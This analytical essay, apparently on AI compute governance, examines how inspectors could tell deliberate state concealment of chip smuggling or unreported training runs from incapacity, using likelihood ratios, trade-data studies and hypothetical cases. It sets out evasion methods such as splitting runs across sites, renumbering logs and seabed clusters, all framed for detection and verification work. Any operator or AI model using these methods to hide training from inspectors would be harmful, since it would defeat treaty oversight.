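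Benlin Yuan allegedly recruited people to inspect the mislabelled goods and agreed to instruct them not to say that the goods were going to China. Arnold & Porter's *DOJ Announces Shutdown of Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network* (2025), a law firm's summary, calls these "sham inspections to mislead U.S. authorities". The Justice Department says that the inspectors worked on behalf of a Hong Kong logistics company, but does not call the inspections fake. These, too, are methods that private traders could use.

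### When hiding says little about the state

How strongly skilled concealment counts as evidence against a state depends on who would have caused the breach if the state were innocent. A smuggler would hide from American suppliers and inspectors whatever the local government thought, while a landlord who forgot to file a form would have nothing to hide. The next table uses invented percentages to compare a state that is evading the rules, either wilfully or by tolerating evasion by others, with two kinds of innocent but incapable state.

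| What inspectors find | Evading state | Incapable state with forgetful landlords | Likelihood ratio | Incapable state with smugglers | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No hiding | 20% | 70% | 0.3 | 15% | 1.3 |
| Clumsy hiding | 50% | 20% | 2.5 | 55% | 0.9 |
| Skilled hiding | 30% | 10% | 3 | 30% | 1 |

Skilled hiding has a ratio of 3 for a missing register entry, as in the earlier worked example, but a ratio of 1 for smuggled chips, where it isn't evidence either way. Selective competence is therefore a better test of undeclared clusters than of leaking export controls. It would regain some value in a smuggling case only if an analyst found a step that needed official authority, such as altering a customs record. The published accounts of the Super Micro and Texas cases describe no such step.

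The table also shows that hiding a cluster clumsily is nearly as incriminating as hiding it skillfully, because most of the evidence of intent comes from the attempt itself. Iran's clean-up of the Kalaye workshop failed, but it still counted against Iran. An analyst who waits for signs of skill will excuse the governments that hide things badly, which are the ones inspectors are most likely to catch.

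A weak state can still have a competent security service, so proof that its chip registry is incompetent does not clear the government of concealment. A government may have nine people in its registry and thousands in its security service because it fears a coup more than it fears unregistered data centres. If the service hides a cluster, the nine officials can truthfully say that they were unable to find it, even though the state is evading the rules. The registry's weakness also makes the cluster easier to hide.

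## Breaches concentrated on the most valuable capabilities

When a state's agencies differ widely in skill, how well a breach is hidden may not show who ordered it. An analyst can also look at which breaches occur. An overworked registry should lose track of unimportant clusters as well as important ones, whereas a government has little reason to hide a cluster that nobody would object to.

If breaches result from a lack of capacity, the nine officials would miss the most entries where there are the most clusters to register or where the paperwork is hardest, as with leased halls. If the evasion is wilful, the missing clusters would be the strategically valuable ones, those large enough for a major training run or those that serve the army. Tolerated evasion should show up as selective enforcement, as in the earlier example of customs officers who catch cigarettes but never servers.

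### Fifteen breaches among 200 items

Suppose an agreement regulates 200 kinds of goods and activities, and its members have marked 40 of them as strategic. Inspectors later find 15 breaches, 11 of them on strategic items. If breaches fell at random, a fifth of them, or 3, should involve strategic items. The binomial formula gives the probability that 11 or more would:

P = the sum, for k from 11 to 15, of C(15, k) × 0.2^k × 0.8^(15−k) ≈ 0.0000125

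Here C(15, k) is the number of ways to choose k breaches out of 15. The probability is about 1 in 80,000. The formula is approximate because it allows the same item to be picked more than once. If the 15 breaches involve 15 different items, the probability is about 1 in 226,000.

The members have to mark the strategic items before anyone looks for breaches, because almost any chip can seem strategic once someone has smuggled it. The analyst also has to allow for shipment volume. If the 40 strategic items make up 60 percent of all shipments, random failure would put 9 of the 15 breaches there on average, and 11 or more about 22 percent of the time. Breaches with a common cause count only once, as in the sign test. If a single smuggling ring committed eight of the 11 strategic breaches, the count falls to four strategic breaches out of eight. Without the volume adjustment, random failure would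 produce at least four about 6 percent of the time.

### Smugglers follow prices

Even if the calculation passes those checks, it rules out only random failure, and private smugglers don't choose goods at random. If the penalty for smuggling a crate is about the same whatever is inside, a trader will fill it with the goods that earn the most, and advanced chips are expensive. Breaches would then cluster on strategic items even if the government had no part in the smuggling and merely failed to stop it.

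The remedy is to compare strategic goods with equally expensive goods that have no strategic use. Suppose 40 of the 160 ordinary items cost as much as the strategic ones, and all four ordinary breaches involve those 40. The fair comparison is then between 40 strategic items with 11 breaches and 40 equally expensive ordinary items with four. If only price mattered, at least 11 of the 15 breaches would involve strategic items about 6 percent of the time.

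The likelihood ratio falls just as steeply. If evasion would put three-quarters of the breaches on strategic items, finding exactly 11 of 15 there is nearly 20,000 times as probable under evasion as under random failure, but only about five times as probable as under smuggling that follows price.

Controlling for price can also hide a government's role. If an army secretly buys smuggled chips, its purchases push up the price. An analyst who then compares the chips with other expensive goods will attribute part of the army's influence to the market.

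### Inspectors look hardest at strategic goods

Inspectors give strategic items more attention, so they find more breaches there. Suppose they examined 24 of the 40 strategic items (60 percent) but only 16 of the 160 ordinary ones (10 percent), and found breaches in 11 of the strategic items (46 percent) and 4 of the ordinary ones (25 percent). If the true breach rates were equal, a gap at least this large in the same direction would appear about 16 percent of the time. If these observed rates held across all 200 items, there would be about 18 strategic breaches and 40 ordinary ones, so most breaches would involve ordinary goods.

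Much smaller differences in scrutiny can spoil the price comparison. If inspectors check strategic items 1.5 times as often as ordinary items of the same price, the likelihood ratio falls from about 5 to 1.3, below the ratio of 2 for this signature in the earlier invented example.

Inspecting a random sample shows where breaches really occur, but the analyst still has to work out why. The US tax authority has intensively audited randomly chosen tax returns. Economists who used the data still disagreed about whether higher tax rates increase evasion, because people who face higher rates also have higher incomes.

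### Missing imports in China

Forensic economists have developed ways to detect evasion in trade records without inspecting anything. Fisman and Wei (2004), in *Tax Rates and Tax Evasion*, compared what Hong Kong said it exported to China with what China said it imported from Hong Kong. Without evasion or error, the two figures for a product should match. They defined the evasion gap as the logarithm of the reported exports minus the logarithm of the reported imports, and tested whether it grew with the tax on the product:

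gap = a + b × tax rate + error

The tax rate combines the tariff and value-added tax. Across 1,663 products in 1998, Fisman and Wei estimated b at 2.93, so one extra percentage point of tax widened the gap by about 3 percent. The tax rate explained only 2 percent of the variation between individual products. The method can therefore detect a tendency across many goods but provides little evidence about any one of them.

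The records were poor because Chinese customs sometimes counted goods from elsewhere as Hong Kong's own. The average gap per product was slightly negative, as if China had recorded more than Hong Kong sent, so it showed no sign of evasion. The test still worked because the tax was the same wherever the goods came from, which gave importers no tax reason to misstate their origin. A similar test on a chip registry would not need an accurate count of all chips, provided that innocent errors were unrelated to strategic value.

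Importers also relabelled goods as similar products with a lower tax. In 1996 the highest and lowest taxes within narrow categories of furniture differed by 20 percentage points on average, and the evasion gap was 64 percent higher for the highest-taxed products. China made furniture taxes uniform in 1997, and the difference in gaps shrank to about 3 percent. This is good evidence that tax caused the gap, since the furniture was presumably no easier to count than the year before. A higher official rate also had no effect on evasion for products fully exempt from tariffs, which is further evidence that tax was the cause.

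Evasion hardly responded to the tax rate when it was low but rose steeply above the median rate of 34 percent. Fisman and Wei suggest that evasion may have a fixed cost, which makes it worthwhile only when the tax is high enough. Smugglers of controlled chips might likewise ignore the cheap ones and concentrate on the most expensive.

### European goods on the way to Russia

After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the European Union banned exports to Russia of many goods, including dual-use goods (those with civilian and military uses), industrial equipment and luxuries. Chupilkin, Javorcik and Plekhanov (2024), in *Lost in transit and other ways of working around trade sanctions*, examined trade with Armenia, Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan, which belong to a customs union with Russia. They used monthly records from 2017 to 2023 and made three comparisons at once: before and after the sanctions,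 sanctioned and unsanctioned goods, and these three countries and the rest of the world. Combining the comparisons kept a general boom in Kyrgyz imports, or a worldwide rise in demand for machine tools, from being mistaken for evasion.

European exports of sanctioned goods to the three countries rose faster than exports of other goods within months of the sanctions. About half of the abnormal exports never appeared in the destination's import records, presumably because the goods stayed in Russia on the way. For example, Armenia and Kyrgyzstan's recorded imports of certain engine parts equaled 95 percent of Europe's reported exports to them in 2021, but only 17 percent in 2022.

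*Trade Sanctions* (Egorov, Korovkin and colleagues, 2025) examined the same trade from the Russian side, using customs records that show both where a good was made and where it was shipped from. Russia's imports of sanctioned products from ten relatively friendly countries, including China and Turkey, rose by 138 percent compared with other trade. Almost all of the increase came from goods made outside those ten countries, and about two-thirds of it came from factories in countries that had imposed sanctions. This rules out the innocent explanation that manufacturers in the friendly countries had found new customers.

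Luxuries can serve as a rough control for price, because they are profitable to smuggle but of little use to an army. The table shows the extra change for each type of sanctioned good relative to unsanctioned goods, with the logarithmic results of Chupilkin and colleagues converted into percentages. The weighted method includes months with no trade and gives large flows more influence.

| What changed | Dual-use | Industrial | Luxury |
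|---|---|---|---|
| European exports to the three countries, months with trade | +38% | +54% | +27% |
| European exports to the three countries, weighted | no clear change | +29% | +54% |
| The three countries' exports to Russia, months with trade | +245% | +98% | no clear change |
| The three countries' exports to Russia, weighted | +243% | no clear change | +323% |
| Recorded arrivals as a share of recorded European exports | −16% | −27% | −20% |

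This table could support either explanation. In months with trade, the three countries' exports of dual-use goods to Russia rose much more than their exports of luxuries, as we would expect under strategic direction. With the weighted method, luxuries rose more. The sanctions clearly caused rerouting, though not clearly in favour of strategic goods.

Even the dual-use increase is ambiguous, because profit could explain it. The average unit price of the three countries' exports to Russia roughly doubled, and prices of dual-use goods rose by about another 70 percent relative to unsanctioned goods. Intermediaries' costs or a shift to more expensive models may explain part of this, but traders looking for large mark-ups would probably have found them in dual-use goods.

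Banks' compliance checks also affected which goods traders rerouted. The extra rise in European exports of sanctioned goods to the three countries was 55 percent for products that rarely need a bank's letter of credit and 21 percent for those that often do. Traders seem to have preferred goods that attracted fewer checks, whatever their strategic value.

### Traders' profit or a government's choice

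The Chinese study measures how importers respond to private gain. China's government wanted the taxes that importers evaded, yet evasion was still concentrated on the goods where it was most profitable. A concentrated pattern can therefore arise even when the government opposes the evasion. Some officials may still have been involved, and Fisman and Wei mention that China had executed some customs officials for tariff evasion.

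The Russian study measures how trade responded to sanctions, but the sanctions and the war raised traders' profits and Russia's need for dual-use goods at about the same time. It also uses product totals, which do not identify the traders. If half of the abnormal exports disappeared inside Russia, the governments named on the shipping papers may never have had a chance to stop them.

A government may also tolerate rerouting for non-strategic reasons, such as income. Chupilkin and colleagues estimate that the additional trade from selected advanced economies through Kyrgyzstan and Armenia equaled 8 to 11 percent of the two countries' GDP in 2022. A government that wanted income from this trade would tolerate smuggled tableware as readily as smuggled machine tools. The evasion would then not concentrate on strategic goods, and the clustering test would not detect that the government had tolerated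 it.

To separate the two motives, an analyst needs cases in which one varies and the other stays the same, such as traders under the same government. *To Comply or Not to Comply* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) used shipping documents from neutral countries and found that firms that sold more to the sanctioning countries complied more, while firms that bought more of their inputs from those countries rerouted more goods to Russia. A government's policy does not easily explain such differences between its own firms, although a permissive policy would leave each firm free to follow its interests.

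Comparing governments gives some support to the political explanation. Scheckenhofer, Teti and Wanner (2025), in *Dodging Trade Sanctions?*, found that after the war began, Russia-friendly countries became 20 percentage points more likely than neutral ones to export military goods to Russia. But friendly countries may also have borders with Russia that are easier to move goods across. Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan have no customs inspections on trade with Russia, according to a report quoted in The Caspian Post's *The Central Asian Corridor Powering Russia’s Wartime Trade*. Central Asian governments deny helping Russia evade sanctions.

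In April 2026, the European Union responded to trade patterns of this kind by banning exports of radios and computer-controlled machine tools to Kyrgyzstan. This was its first use of a power to restrict trade with a whole country because of circumvention, according to *Russia’s war of aggression against Ukraine*, a statement from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS). Draft EU figures reported by the broadcaster RFE/RL showed that exports of these goods to Kyrgyzstan in the first ten months of 2025 were nearly 800 percent above their pre-invasion level. Kyrgyz exports of the same goods to Russia had risen by about 1,200 percent.

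These increases are less distinctive than they look. Chupilkin and colleagues found that European exports of all goods to Kyrgyzstan in 2022 and 2023 had already averaged 5.7 times their earlier level. The EU's analysis also focused on a list of high-priority goods, so it would have found a surge in strategic goods whether or not exports of other goods, such as handbags, had surged. Kyrgyzstan was not the main route either. bne IntelliNews' *EU imposes “anti-circumvention” sanctions on Kyrgyzstan for assisting Russia* reports that researchers at the Ifo Institute in Munich had named Turkey in February as the leading route for European military goods.

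The EU accused Kyrgyzstan of a "systematic and persistent failure" to stop the flow, as quoted by Kharon, a sanctions research firm. That phrase could describe either a government that was unable to stop it or one that chose not to.

Finding out who received the goods would help, as it would for smuggled AI chips. Records of individual shipments sometimes show this, which trade totals cannot do. NTI's *Signals in the Noise* describes a two-year project that searched such records for illicit nuclear trade. The project used machine learning to find 50 new leads in more than four million records, and the US government later added at least ten entities it had identified to an export control list.

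A military recipient is still ambiguous evidence of deliberate concealment. An army can buy from a dealer without knowing how the goods arrived, or it can buy through a company that looks civilian. For a transit country, the recipient is mostly evidence of someone else's purpose. If a European radio passed through Kyrgyzstan to a Russian drone factory, its destination shows what Russia wanted it for. To implicate the Kyrgyz government, an investigator would need evidence about Kyrgyz officials, such as an order to let the shipment through.

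## Applying the tests to unreported training runs

Customs records can show where a radio went, but a training run crosses no border. An investigator has to calculate what a group of chips could have computed, compare the answer with what the operator declared, and then find out why the two differ. The calculation is one multiplication:

total FLOP = chips × speed × utilisation × time

A chip's speed is the most operations it can perform in a second, and utilisation is the share of that speed it sustains on a real job. An H100 is about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with the more precise 16-bit numbers assumed so far. In their draft agreement, Scher and colleagues assume 8-bit arithmetic and 50 percent utilisation, which gives about 10^15 operations a second per chip. The table applies that rate to the draft's two main limits on training and adds their view of how easily governments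 could find a site of each size.

| H100s | Time to 10^22 FLOP | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Finding the site |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 7.3 days | 2 years | very hard |
| 100 | 28 hours | 117 days | hard |
| 1,000 | 2.8 hours | 12 days | unclear |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 28 hours | probably fairly easy |
| 100,000 | under 2 minutes | 2.8 hours | easy |

The row for 1,000 chips is the difficult case because a cluster of that size could finish a forbidden run in under two weeks, and nobody can be confident that intelligence agencies would find it.

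### The draft agreement's limits and register

Oversight begins at 10^22 FLOP. Before starting a larger run, a state must provide the training code, the data and an estimate of the total FLOP, and American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve in writing. The draft bans training above 10^24 FLOP, and a separate limit of 10^23 FLOP applies to further training of models that existed before the agreement. These limits are low enough that the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, exceeds the ban threshold at about 3 × 10^24 FLOP.

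A register of chips supports the limits. Every cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents must be in a declared facility, and each state lists the chips by location, type, quantity and serial number. States must update the list at least every 90 days, so an honest entry can be almost three months old. Smaller clusters are exempt because 16 H100s would need two years to reach the ban's compute threshold.

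MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) simulated training spread over many unregistered sites and found that computing speed is an incomplete measure of what a small cluster can contribute. It therefore added a memory limit, so a cluster now also counts if its chips hold more than 1,280 gigabytes, the amount in sixteen H100s. MIRI estimates that the memory limit nearly doubles the cost of secretly training a leading model on unregistered clusters and makes five times as many clusters necessary.

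The amendment also creates a new way for a laboratory to fail to register by mistake. Nvidia's H200 computes at the same speed as the H100 but has 141 gigabytes of memory instead of 80. A laboratory with ten H200s did not have to register under the original text but does under the new one, and it will miss the change if it still counts its chips by speed.

### Laws that already require reports

The laws in force in December 2026 have much higher compute thresholds. The EU's AI Act sets its threshold at 10^25 FLOP and gives a developer two weeks to notify the European Commission after a model passes it, or after learning that it will. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers of models above 10^26 FLOP. It requires them to report serious safety incidents and requires the largest of them to publish safety frameworks, but it doesn't require anyone to report each training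 run. New York's RAISE Act is similar and is due to take effect in January 2027. No developer is publicly known to have failed to report a run under these laws.

The clean record may partly reflect where the thresholds are set. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, said on 4 December that a threshold of 10^26 FLOPs alone can miss capable models, according to the Chinese news outlet IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10^25 FLOPs for large developers since June.

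### How an honest operator ends up with an unreported run

Operators can disagree in good faith about what to count. Suppose an operator tests 50 settings for a new model in small runs of 3 × 10^20 FLOP each, keeps the best and abandons the rest. Each run is far below 10^22 FLOP, but together they total 1.5 × 10^22. The draft treats such a search as a training run if it is "large-scale", but doesn't define the term.

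Synthetic data raises a similar question. The draft defines training as a process that adjusts a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Using an old model to write practice material for a new one doesn't adjust any parameters, so an operator could reasonably leave that work out of its report. An inspector metering electricity use would still detect it.

Later stages of training are also easy to miss. After the main run, developers use more compute to teach a model to reason. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* estimates that this stage took less than a tenth as much compute for OpenAI's o1 as the main run of GPT-4o, but that such compute had been growing tenfold every three to five months. If a ministry's reporting form covers only the main run, the totals it collects will be accurate when the form is issued but far too low a year later.

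Some training runs use more compute than planned. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) notes that developers can only estimate compute before training and calculate it afterwards. An operator that expects to use 9 × 10^21 FLOP has nothing to report. If the results are still improving and it extends the run by a fifth, the total rises to 1.08 × 10^22 FLOP. The run now requires a report, which was due before it began. The operator's next step is informative, because the draft requires a state that discovers such a run to report it and halt it until it is approved. An honest operator therefore has an obvious way to correct the omission. It may still hesitate, because the draft presumes that any unauthorised development beyond its limits aims at superintelligence.

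A state can also make a false declaration even if no official lied. The nine officials in the telecommunications ministry have no meters in the data halls, so they pass on the totals that operators give them, whether or not those totals are correct.

### When the outside estimate is wrong

Sometimes the declaration is accurate and outside estimates are wrong. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that public estimates of the compute behind the company's models had typically been too high. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP. Willison (2025) posted a note with an earlier correction, which Anthropic had sent to an article's author after publication, stating that Claude Sonnet 3.7 was not a 10^26 FLOP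 model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train.

A bias like this would make honest reports look false. Suppose outside estimates are typically double the true figure, and individual estimates scatter around that level by another factor of two. About 84 percent of truthful declarations would then be lower than the corresponding estimates. If a developer made 12 truthful declarations, there would be about a 40 percent chance that at least 11 appeared understated. A sign test that ignored the bias would put that chance at 0.3 percent.

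Outsiders probably overestimate training compute because they infer it from a model's abilities or its developer's spending. McCandlish attributes much of the recent gain in ability to better algorithms. Spending is misleading too. *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts the company's bill for computing and related infrastructure at almost $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, but much of that presumably paid for experiments and for serving customers.

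The correction may not carry over to other developers, since Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than its rivals. A reply to backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, also points out that the word "most" leaves room for some larger Claude models. The post itself uses the same figures to reach the gloomier conclusion that unmonitored clusters may soon be dangerous, or may already be, if leading models need so little compute. At the draft's rate, 10,000 H100s need about four months for 10^26 FLOP but only 12 days for 10^25. Scher and colleagues estimate that the compute needed for a given ability falls about threefold a year, so the clusters worth watching get smaller every year.

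### Gaps in the logs

An operator that withholds logs is obstructing inspectors, and compute accounting shows how much computing the missing logs could hide. A run of 10^24 FLOP takes about 280,000 chip-hours. The building with 20,000 H100-equivalents supplies that many in 14 hours, so 14 hours of missing logs would be enough to hide a forbidden run. Over 30 days the building supplies 14.4 million chip-hours, and its operator would have to account for 98 percent of them to rule out one such run.

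Honest operators lose logs too, when a disk fills up or software deletes old records. Such losses should usually affect every cluster that runs the same software. A gap confined to certain weeks at one cluster is more suspicious, especially if the electricity meter shows a full load during the gap. Even a full load doesn't prove that anyone was training a model, because chips also draw power when they run existing models for customers.

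Better record-keeping would narrow the gaps but not close them. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that AI companies log the chip-hours, user, model and purpose of every job. They consider the basic version too easy to cheat, but argue that stronger auditing could hold the error to about 6 percent. That may be good enough for their purpose of checking how a company divides its compute between research that makes models more capable and everything else. But in the 20,000-chip building, 6 percent of 90 days' work is 2.6 million chip-hours, enough for about nine forbidden runs.

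Other evidence may cover the missing weeks. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes six largely independent layers of verification. Three are technical: security features inside the chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things such as power. The other three rely on whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence agencies. The technical layers could give the most precise answers, but according to the study, states could likely circumvent them until engineers make substantial progress. For now, an investigator who finds a gap in the logs would mostly have to ask people about it, and the value of their answers depends on their loyalty and skill at lying.

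The study also focuses on training runs that use thousands of chips for several months. Two thousand H100s running for two months would perform about 10^25 FLOP, ten times the threshold for the draft's ban, so the smallest banned runs are below the scale the study examined.

### Totals just under a limit

Declared totals that bunch just below 10^24 FLOP may reflect legal planning, even though they look like errors in the operator's favour. A sensible operator will plan its largest run to end slightly under the ban's threshold. Chip holdings should also bunch at 16 H100s, the most a laboratory can own without registering, simply because H100s commonly come in servers of eight and two servers hold exactly 16.

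Inspectors can check whether anyone has understated the totals by re-running samples of the logged work and comparing runs near the limit with runs far below it. Suppose they check 12 of each and find that 10 of the runs near the limit were larger than declared, against 3 of the others. If both groups had the same error rate, a difference at least that large in the same direction would arise about 0.6 percent of the time. The comparison also helps guard against a general bias in the inspectors' estimates, because such a bias would affect both groups. It would still mislead if the estimates were worse for large runs than for small ones.

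### Work split between sites and accounts

When a customer breaks a large deposit into small ones to avoid a report, banks call it structuring. Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, look for the same pattern in AI training. They use records that cloud companies mostly keep already, such as who rented the chips, for how long, and how much data passed between the machines.

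Their first rule sorts individual jobs. A job counts as training if its total operations, its operations per second and the bandwidth between its machines all exceed set levels, and as potential training if any one of them does. A second rule adds up a customer's suspect jobs, including those that run in sequence and those that run in parallel and exchange data. If the combined total or speed is too high, the customer is referred to an inspector. Disguising a job does little to evade these rules, because fake activity can only add to the operations the job needs.

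Seferis and Fist prefer false alarms to missed runs, so with a legal threshold of 10^26 FLOP, they suggest examining jobs from 10^24 upwards. That is sensible for screening, but it makes a flag weak evidence of intent. If the rules flagged 95 percent of split runs and 30 percent of ordinary large customers, the likelihood ratio would be about 3. Honest companies also split their work, for instance because no single site has enough electricity. Applying the same hundredfold margin to the draft's 10^22 limit would catch jobs of 10^20 FLOP, which sixteen H100s finish in under two hours, so the rules would constantly flag ordinary customers.

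The method would fail if the parts of a run needed almost no contact with one another. Experiments have already cut the traffic about 500-fold, though only with models of at most a billion parameters on four servers with eight H100s each. A more basic problem is that the method relies on cloud companies to report honestly. That suits a government looking for a cheating customer, but a government that ordered the run may also control the company that keeps the records.

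MIRI expects a secret network of small clusters to have human witnesses. Training a leading model this way would require tens of thousands of sites, each visited by technicians who might report it. Inspectors might also find network traffic between the sites. An oversight could easily explain a few unregistered clusters, but not thousands that exchange data.

### Chips written off and sites out of sight

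Missing chips and hidden sites help show how much trouble someone took to conceal a run. Under the draft, a broken chip stays on the register as a working one until officials have certified its destruction, so inspectors can ask to see it. A careless operator can usually produce the dead chips, even if the count is slightly wrong. An operator that has written off 800 chips and can't produce any of them is more suspicious, because 800 H100s could complete a forbidden run in about two weeks.

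The rate of write-offs is a weaker clue. If a site with 20,000 chips reports that 6 percent broke in a year when similar sites lost 2 percent, a bad batch or a failed cooling system may explain the extra 800 failures. If so, the manufacturer's records or the repair bills should show it.

*Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) examines an exotic kind of hidden site, a cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents on the seabed. The paper finds the power supply and cooling feasible, but maintenance is the main obstacle. When Meta trained a Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, unexpected problems interrupted training 419 times in 54 days, and many common repairs require someone to reseat a part or clean a connector by hand.

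The cluster would be difficult to detect once it was operating. In most coastal waters, natural variation in sea temperature would mask its heat. A sensor might pick up the hum of its transformers from 5 to 20 kilometres away, but ships and wind farms hum at the same frequency. Satellites could not detect the cluster itself, but they could detect its construction, because only about 60 ships in the world lay submarine cables, and perhaps 20 to 30 of those can lay a power cable of this kind. Repair visits would also be visible.

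The cost of such a site is stronger evidence of intent than its invisibility. Teague and colleagues conclude that such a site would make sense only for an operator that cared more about concealment than about cost or performance. A company might put chips in an unmarked warehouse because the rent was low, but it has no comparable reason to put a huge training cluster where nobody can repair it. Some underwater data centres are run as businesses, including one that the Chinese company Highlander operates off Hainan, but the researchers expect commercial sites to look very different from ones built for evasion.

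Teague and colleagues are less convincing on refusals. They argue that a state would attract suspicion if it rejected a treaty clause allowing seabed microphones or underwater surveys. But any state with submarines has reason to keep foreign microphones away from its coast, so the refusal may have a likelihood ratio close to 1. They also judge that a cluster is easier to hide underground or in a data centre disguised as an ordinary industrial building than on the seabed, so a coastal survey that finds nothing should lower the odds of a hidden cluster only slightly.

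### Which runs go missing

If a government is directing the evasion, the missing runs should be the valuable ones. Size is a poor guide to value. Epoch AI argues that computation used for reasoning can improve a model far more than the same amount used for the main run, so an analyst who ranks missing runs by FLOP may overlook a valuable one.

The profit motive could again explain unreported runs. An operator that reports a run under the draft must let foreign officials examine its code and data, and a company has the most to lose from this with its best models. Private firms would therefore hide their most valuable runs first, whether or not their government was involved. Unreported military runs would be stronger evidence of government involvement, provided that the ministry had managed to register commercial runs of similar size.

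### DeepSeek's Blackwell chips

No treaty obliged DeepSeek to report its training runs to a foreign government, so the nearest real case concerns chips. In 2026, American officials alleged that DeepSeek had trained a model on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which need an American licence for export to China, and was hiding it. Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell* notes that the officials published no technical evidence.

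A model's parameters start out as random numbers, and traces of those numbers survive in the finished model. In a November 2026 analysis, Unemployment Labs searched for the hardware that would reproduce them. Two DeepSeek models released in April 2026, V4-Flash and V4-Pro, matched Blackwell chips. The method also gave the right answer for all 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware. Unemployment Labs estimates from the size of the models and their training data that V4-Flash needed about 1,000 to 1,500 Blackwells and V4-Pro about 2,000 to 2,500. For the older DeepSeek-V3, the same calculation gives 2,000 to 2,500 chips, which is consistent with the 2,048 that DeepSeek disclosed.

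This is strong evidence that DeepSeek had access to Blackwells, and makes it likely that DeepSeek trained on them. It does not show where the chips were, how DeepSeek got access or whether anyone broke a rule. Smuggling is only one possibility. *Trump officials fear a loophole let Chinese firms buy Nvidia Blackwells* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in June 2026, American officials feared a gap in the rules had let Chinese firms buy Blackwells through subsidiaries abroad. In July, a White House official accused another Chinese laboratory, Moonshot AI, of using Blackwells in Thailand and also acquiring servers of its own, according to *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (ChinaTechNews, 2026).

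The analysis offers little support for the claim of concealment. DeepSeek itself published the models that carried the traces, which a laboratory determined to erase the evidence would be unlikely to do if it knew what the files contained. DeepSeek may not have known, in which case the release shows only that its concealment was incomplete.

Washington's response doesn't show how strong the case is either. The United States considered blacklisting DeepSeek for helping China's military and intelligence services but held back to avoid raising tensions, according to *The US almost blacklisted DeepSeek for contributing to China’s military and intelligence* (Collins, 2026).

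### Nine missing days

This section applies the four tests to a hypothetical computing centre with 8,000 H100s in a state that has joined the draft agreement. Inspectors must determine whether the centre hid a forbidden run and whether the government ordered or tolerated it. Each finding therefore gets two likelihood ratios, one for each question. These ratios are also hypothetical.

| Test | Finding | Hidden run, against an honest fault | Government involved, against the centre acting alone |
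|---|---|---|---|
| Obstruction | Logs are missing for nine days in March, but the ministry promptly supplies electricity readings that show a full load | 6 | 0.5 |
| Favourable errors | 12 of 14 declared totals are below the inspectors' estimates | 1.2 | 1 |
| Skilled hiding | Someone renumbered the log so that the gap would not show | 5 | 1 |
| Concentration | All 8,000 chips were linked as one machine only on those nine days | 1 | 1 |
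| Combined | | 36 | 0.5 |

In nine days the centre could have performed about 6 × 10^24 FLOP, six times the limit set by the ban. The low totals barely strengthen the case for concealment, because outside estimates tend to be too high. The timing of the gap doesn't strengthen it at all, because a logging server is also most likely to fail when every chip is working at once. The renumbering is hard to explain innocently, although a botched repair might have caused it. Anyone with access to the centre's computers could have done it, so it doesn't implicate the government.

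If one such gap in ten hides a forbidden run, the odds start at 1 to 9 and rise to 4 to 1, a probability of 80 percent. Suppose also that governments are involved in one hidden run in three. The odds of government involvement then start at 1 to 2, and the ministry's help lowers them to 1 to 4, a probability of 20 percent. The probability that there was a hidden run and the government took part in it is 0.8 × 0.2, or 16 percent. Inspectors would have good reason to search the centre for a model, but not to accuse the state.

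If the ministry had refused to hand over the electricity readings, the inspectors would know less about the run and suspect the government more. Without proof of a full load, the first ratio for a hidden run might fall from 6 to 3, which would reduce the probability of a hidden run to 67 percent. If a refusal were three times as likely from a government that was involved as from one that was not, then if there was a hidden run, the probability that the government was involved would rise to 60 percent. The probability of both a hidden run and government involvement would rise to 40 percent.

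## Applying the tests to governments whose chip controls leak

The state with the 8,000-chip computing centre had joined an agreement, so a hidden run there would have broken a promise to other governments. But chip smugglers evade American export controls, which most of the governments whose ports and warehouses they use never agreed to enforce.

### One country's law

The United States requires a licence to send advanced AI chips to China. The rule also covers goods already in third countries and chips that foreign factories make with American technology. A trader in Penang who ships a server to Shenzhen without a licence may therefore be breaking American law. Whether Malaysia has done anything wrong by letting the server leave depends on what it has promised.

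Singapore says openly that it "does not enforce unilateral export controls imposed by other countries" (Ministry of Home Affairs, *Singapore’s Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd*, 2026). It expects companies to take such controls into account, and objects if they use fraud to get around them. China rejects the American controls altogether. Since 2021, its commerce ministry has had the power to forbid Chinese companies to comply with foreign laws that it considers improperly extraterritorial.

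Governments' promises do not fill the gap. A 2004 United Nations Security Council resolution requires every state to control trade in goods related to nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, but it does not mention AI chips. The Wassenaar Arrangement, in which 42 states coordinate controls on dual-use goods, leaves enforcement to its members, and Singapore, Malaysia, Taiwan and China are not members. Malaysia came closer to a promise in October 2025, when it signed a trade agreement with the United States that covered cooperation on export controls, but signing the agreement did not bring it into force.

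The four tests check for concealment, and a government that has promised nothing has little to conceal. It can welcome inspectors, keep accurate books and still let every chip through. Suppose 5 percent of openly permissive governments would refuse a visit, compared with the 15 percent assumed earlier for governments that lack capacity. A refusal would then have a likelihood ratio of one-third, making it evidence against deliberate tolerance.

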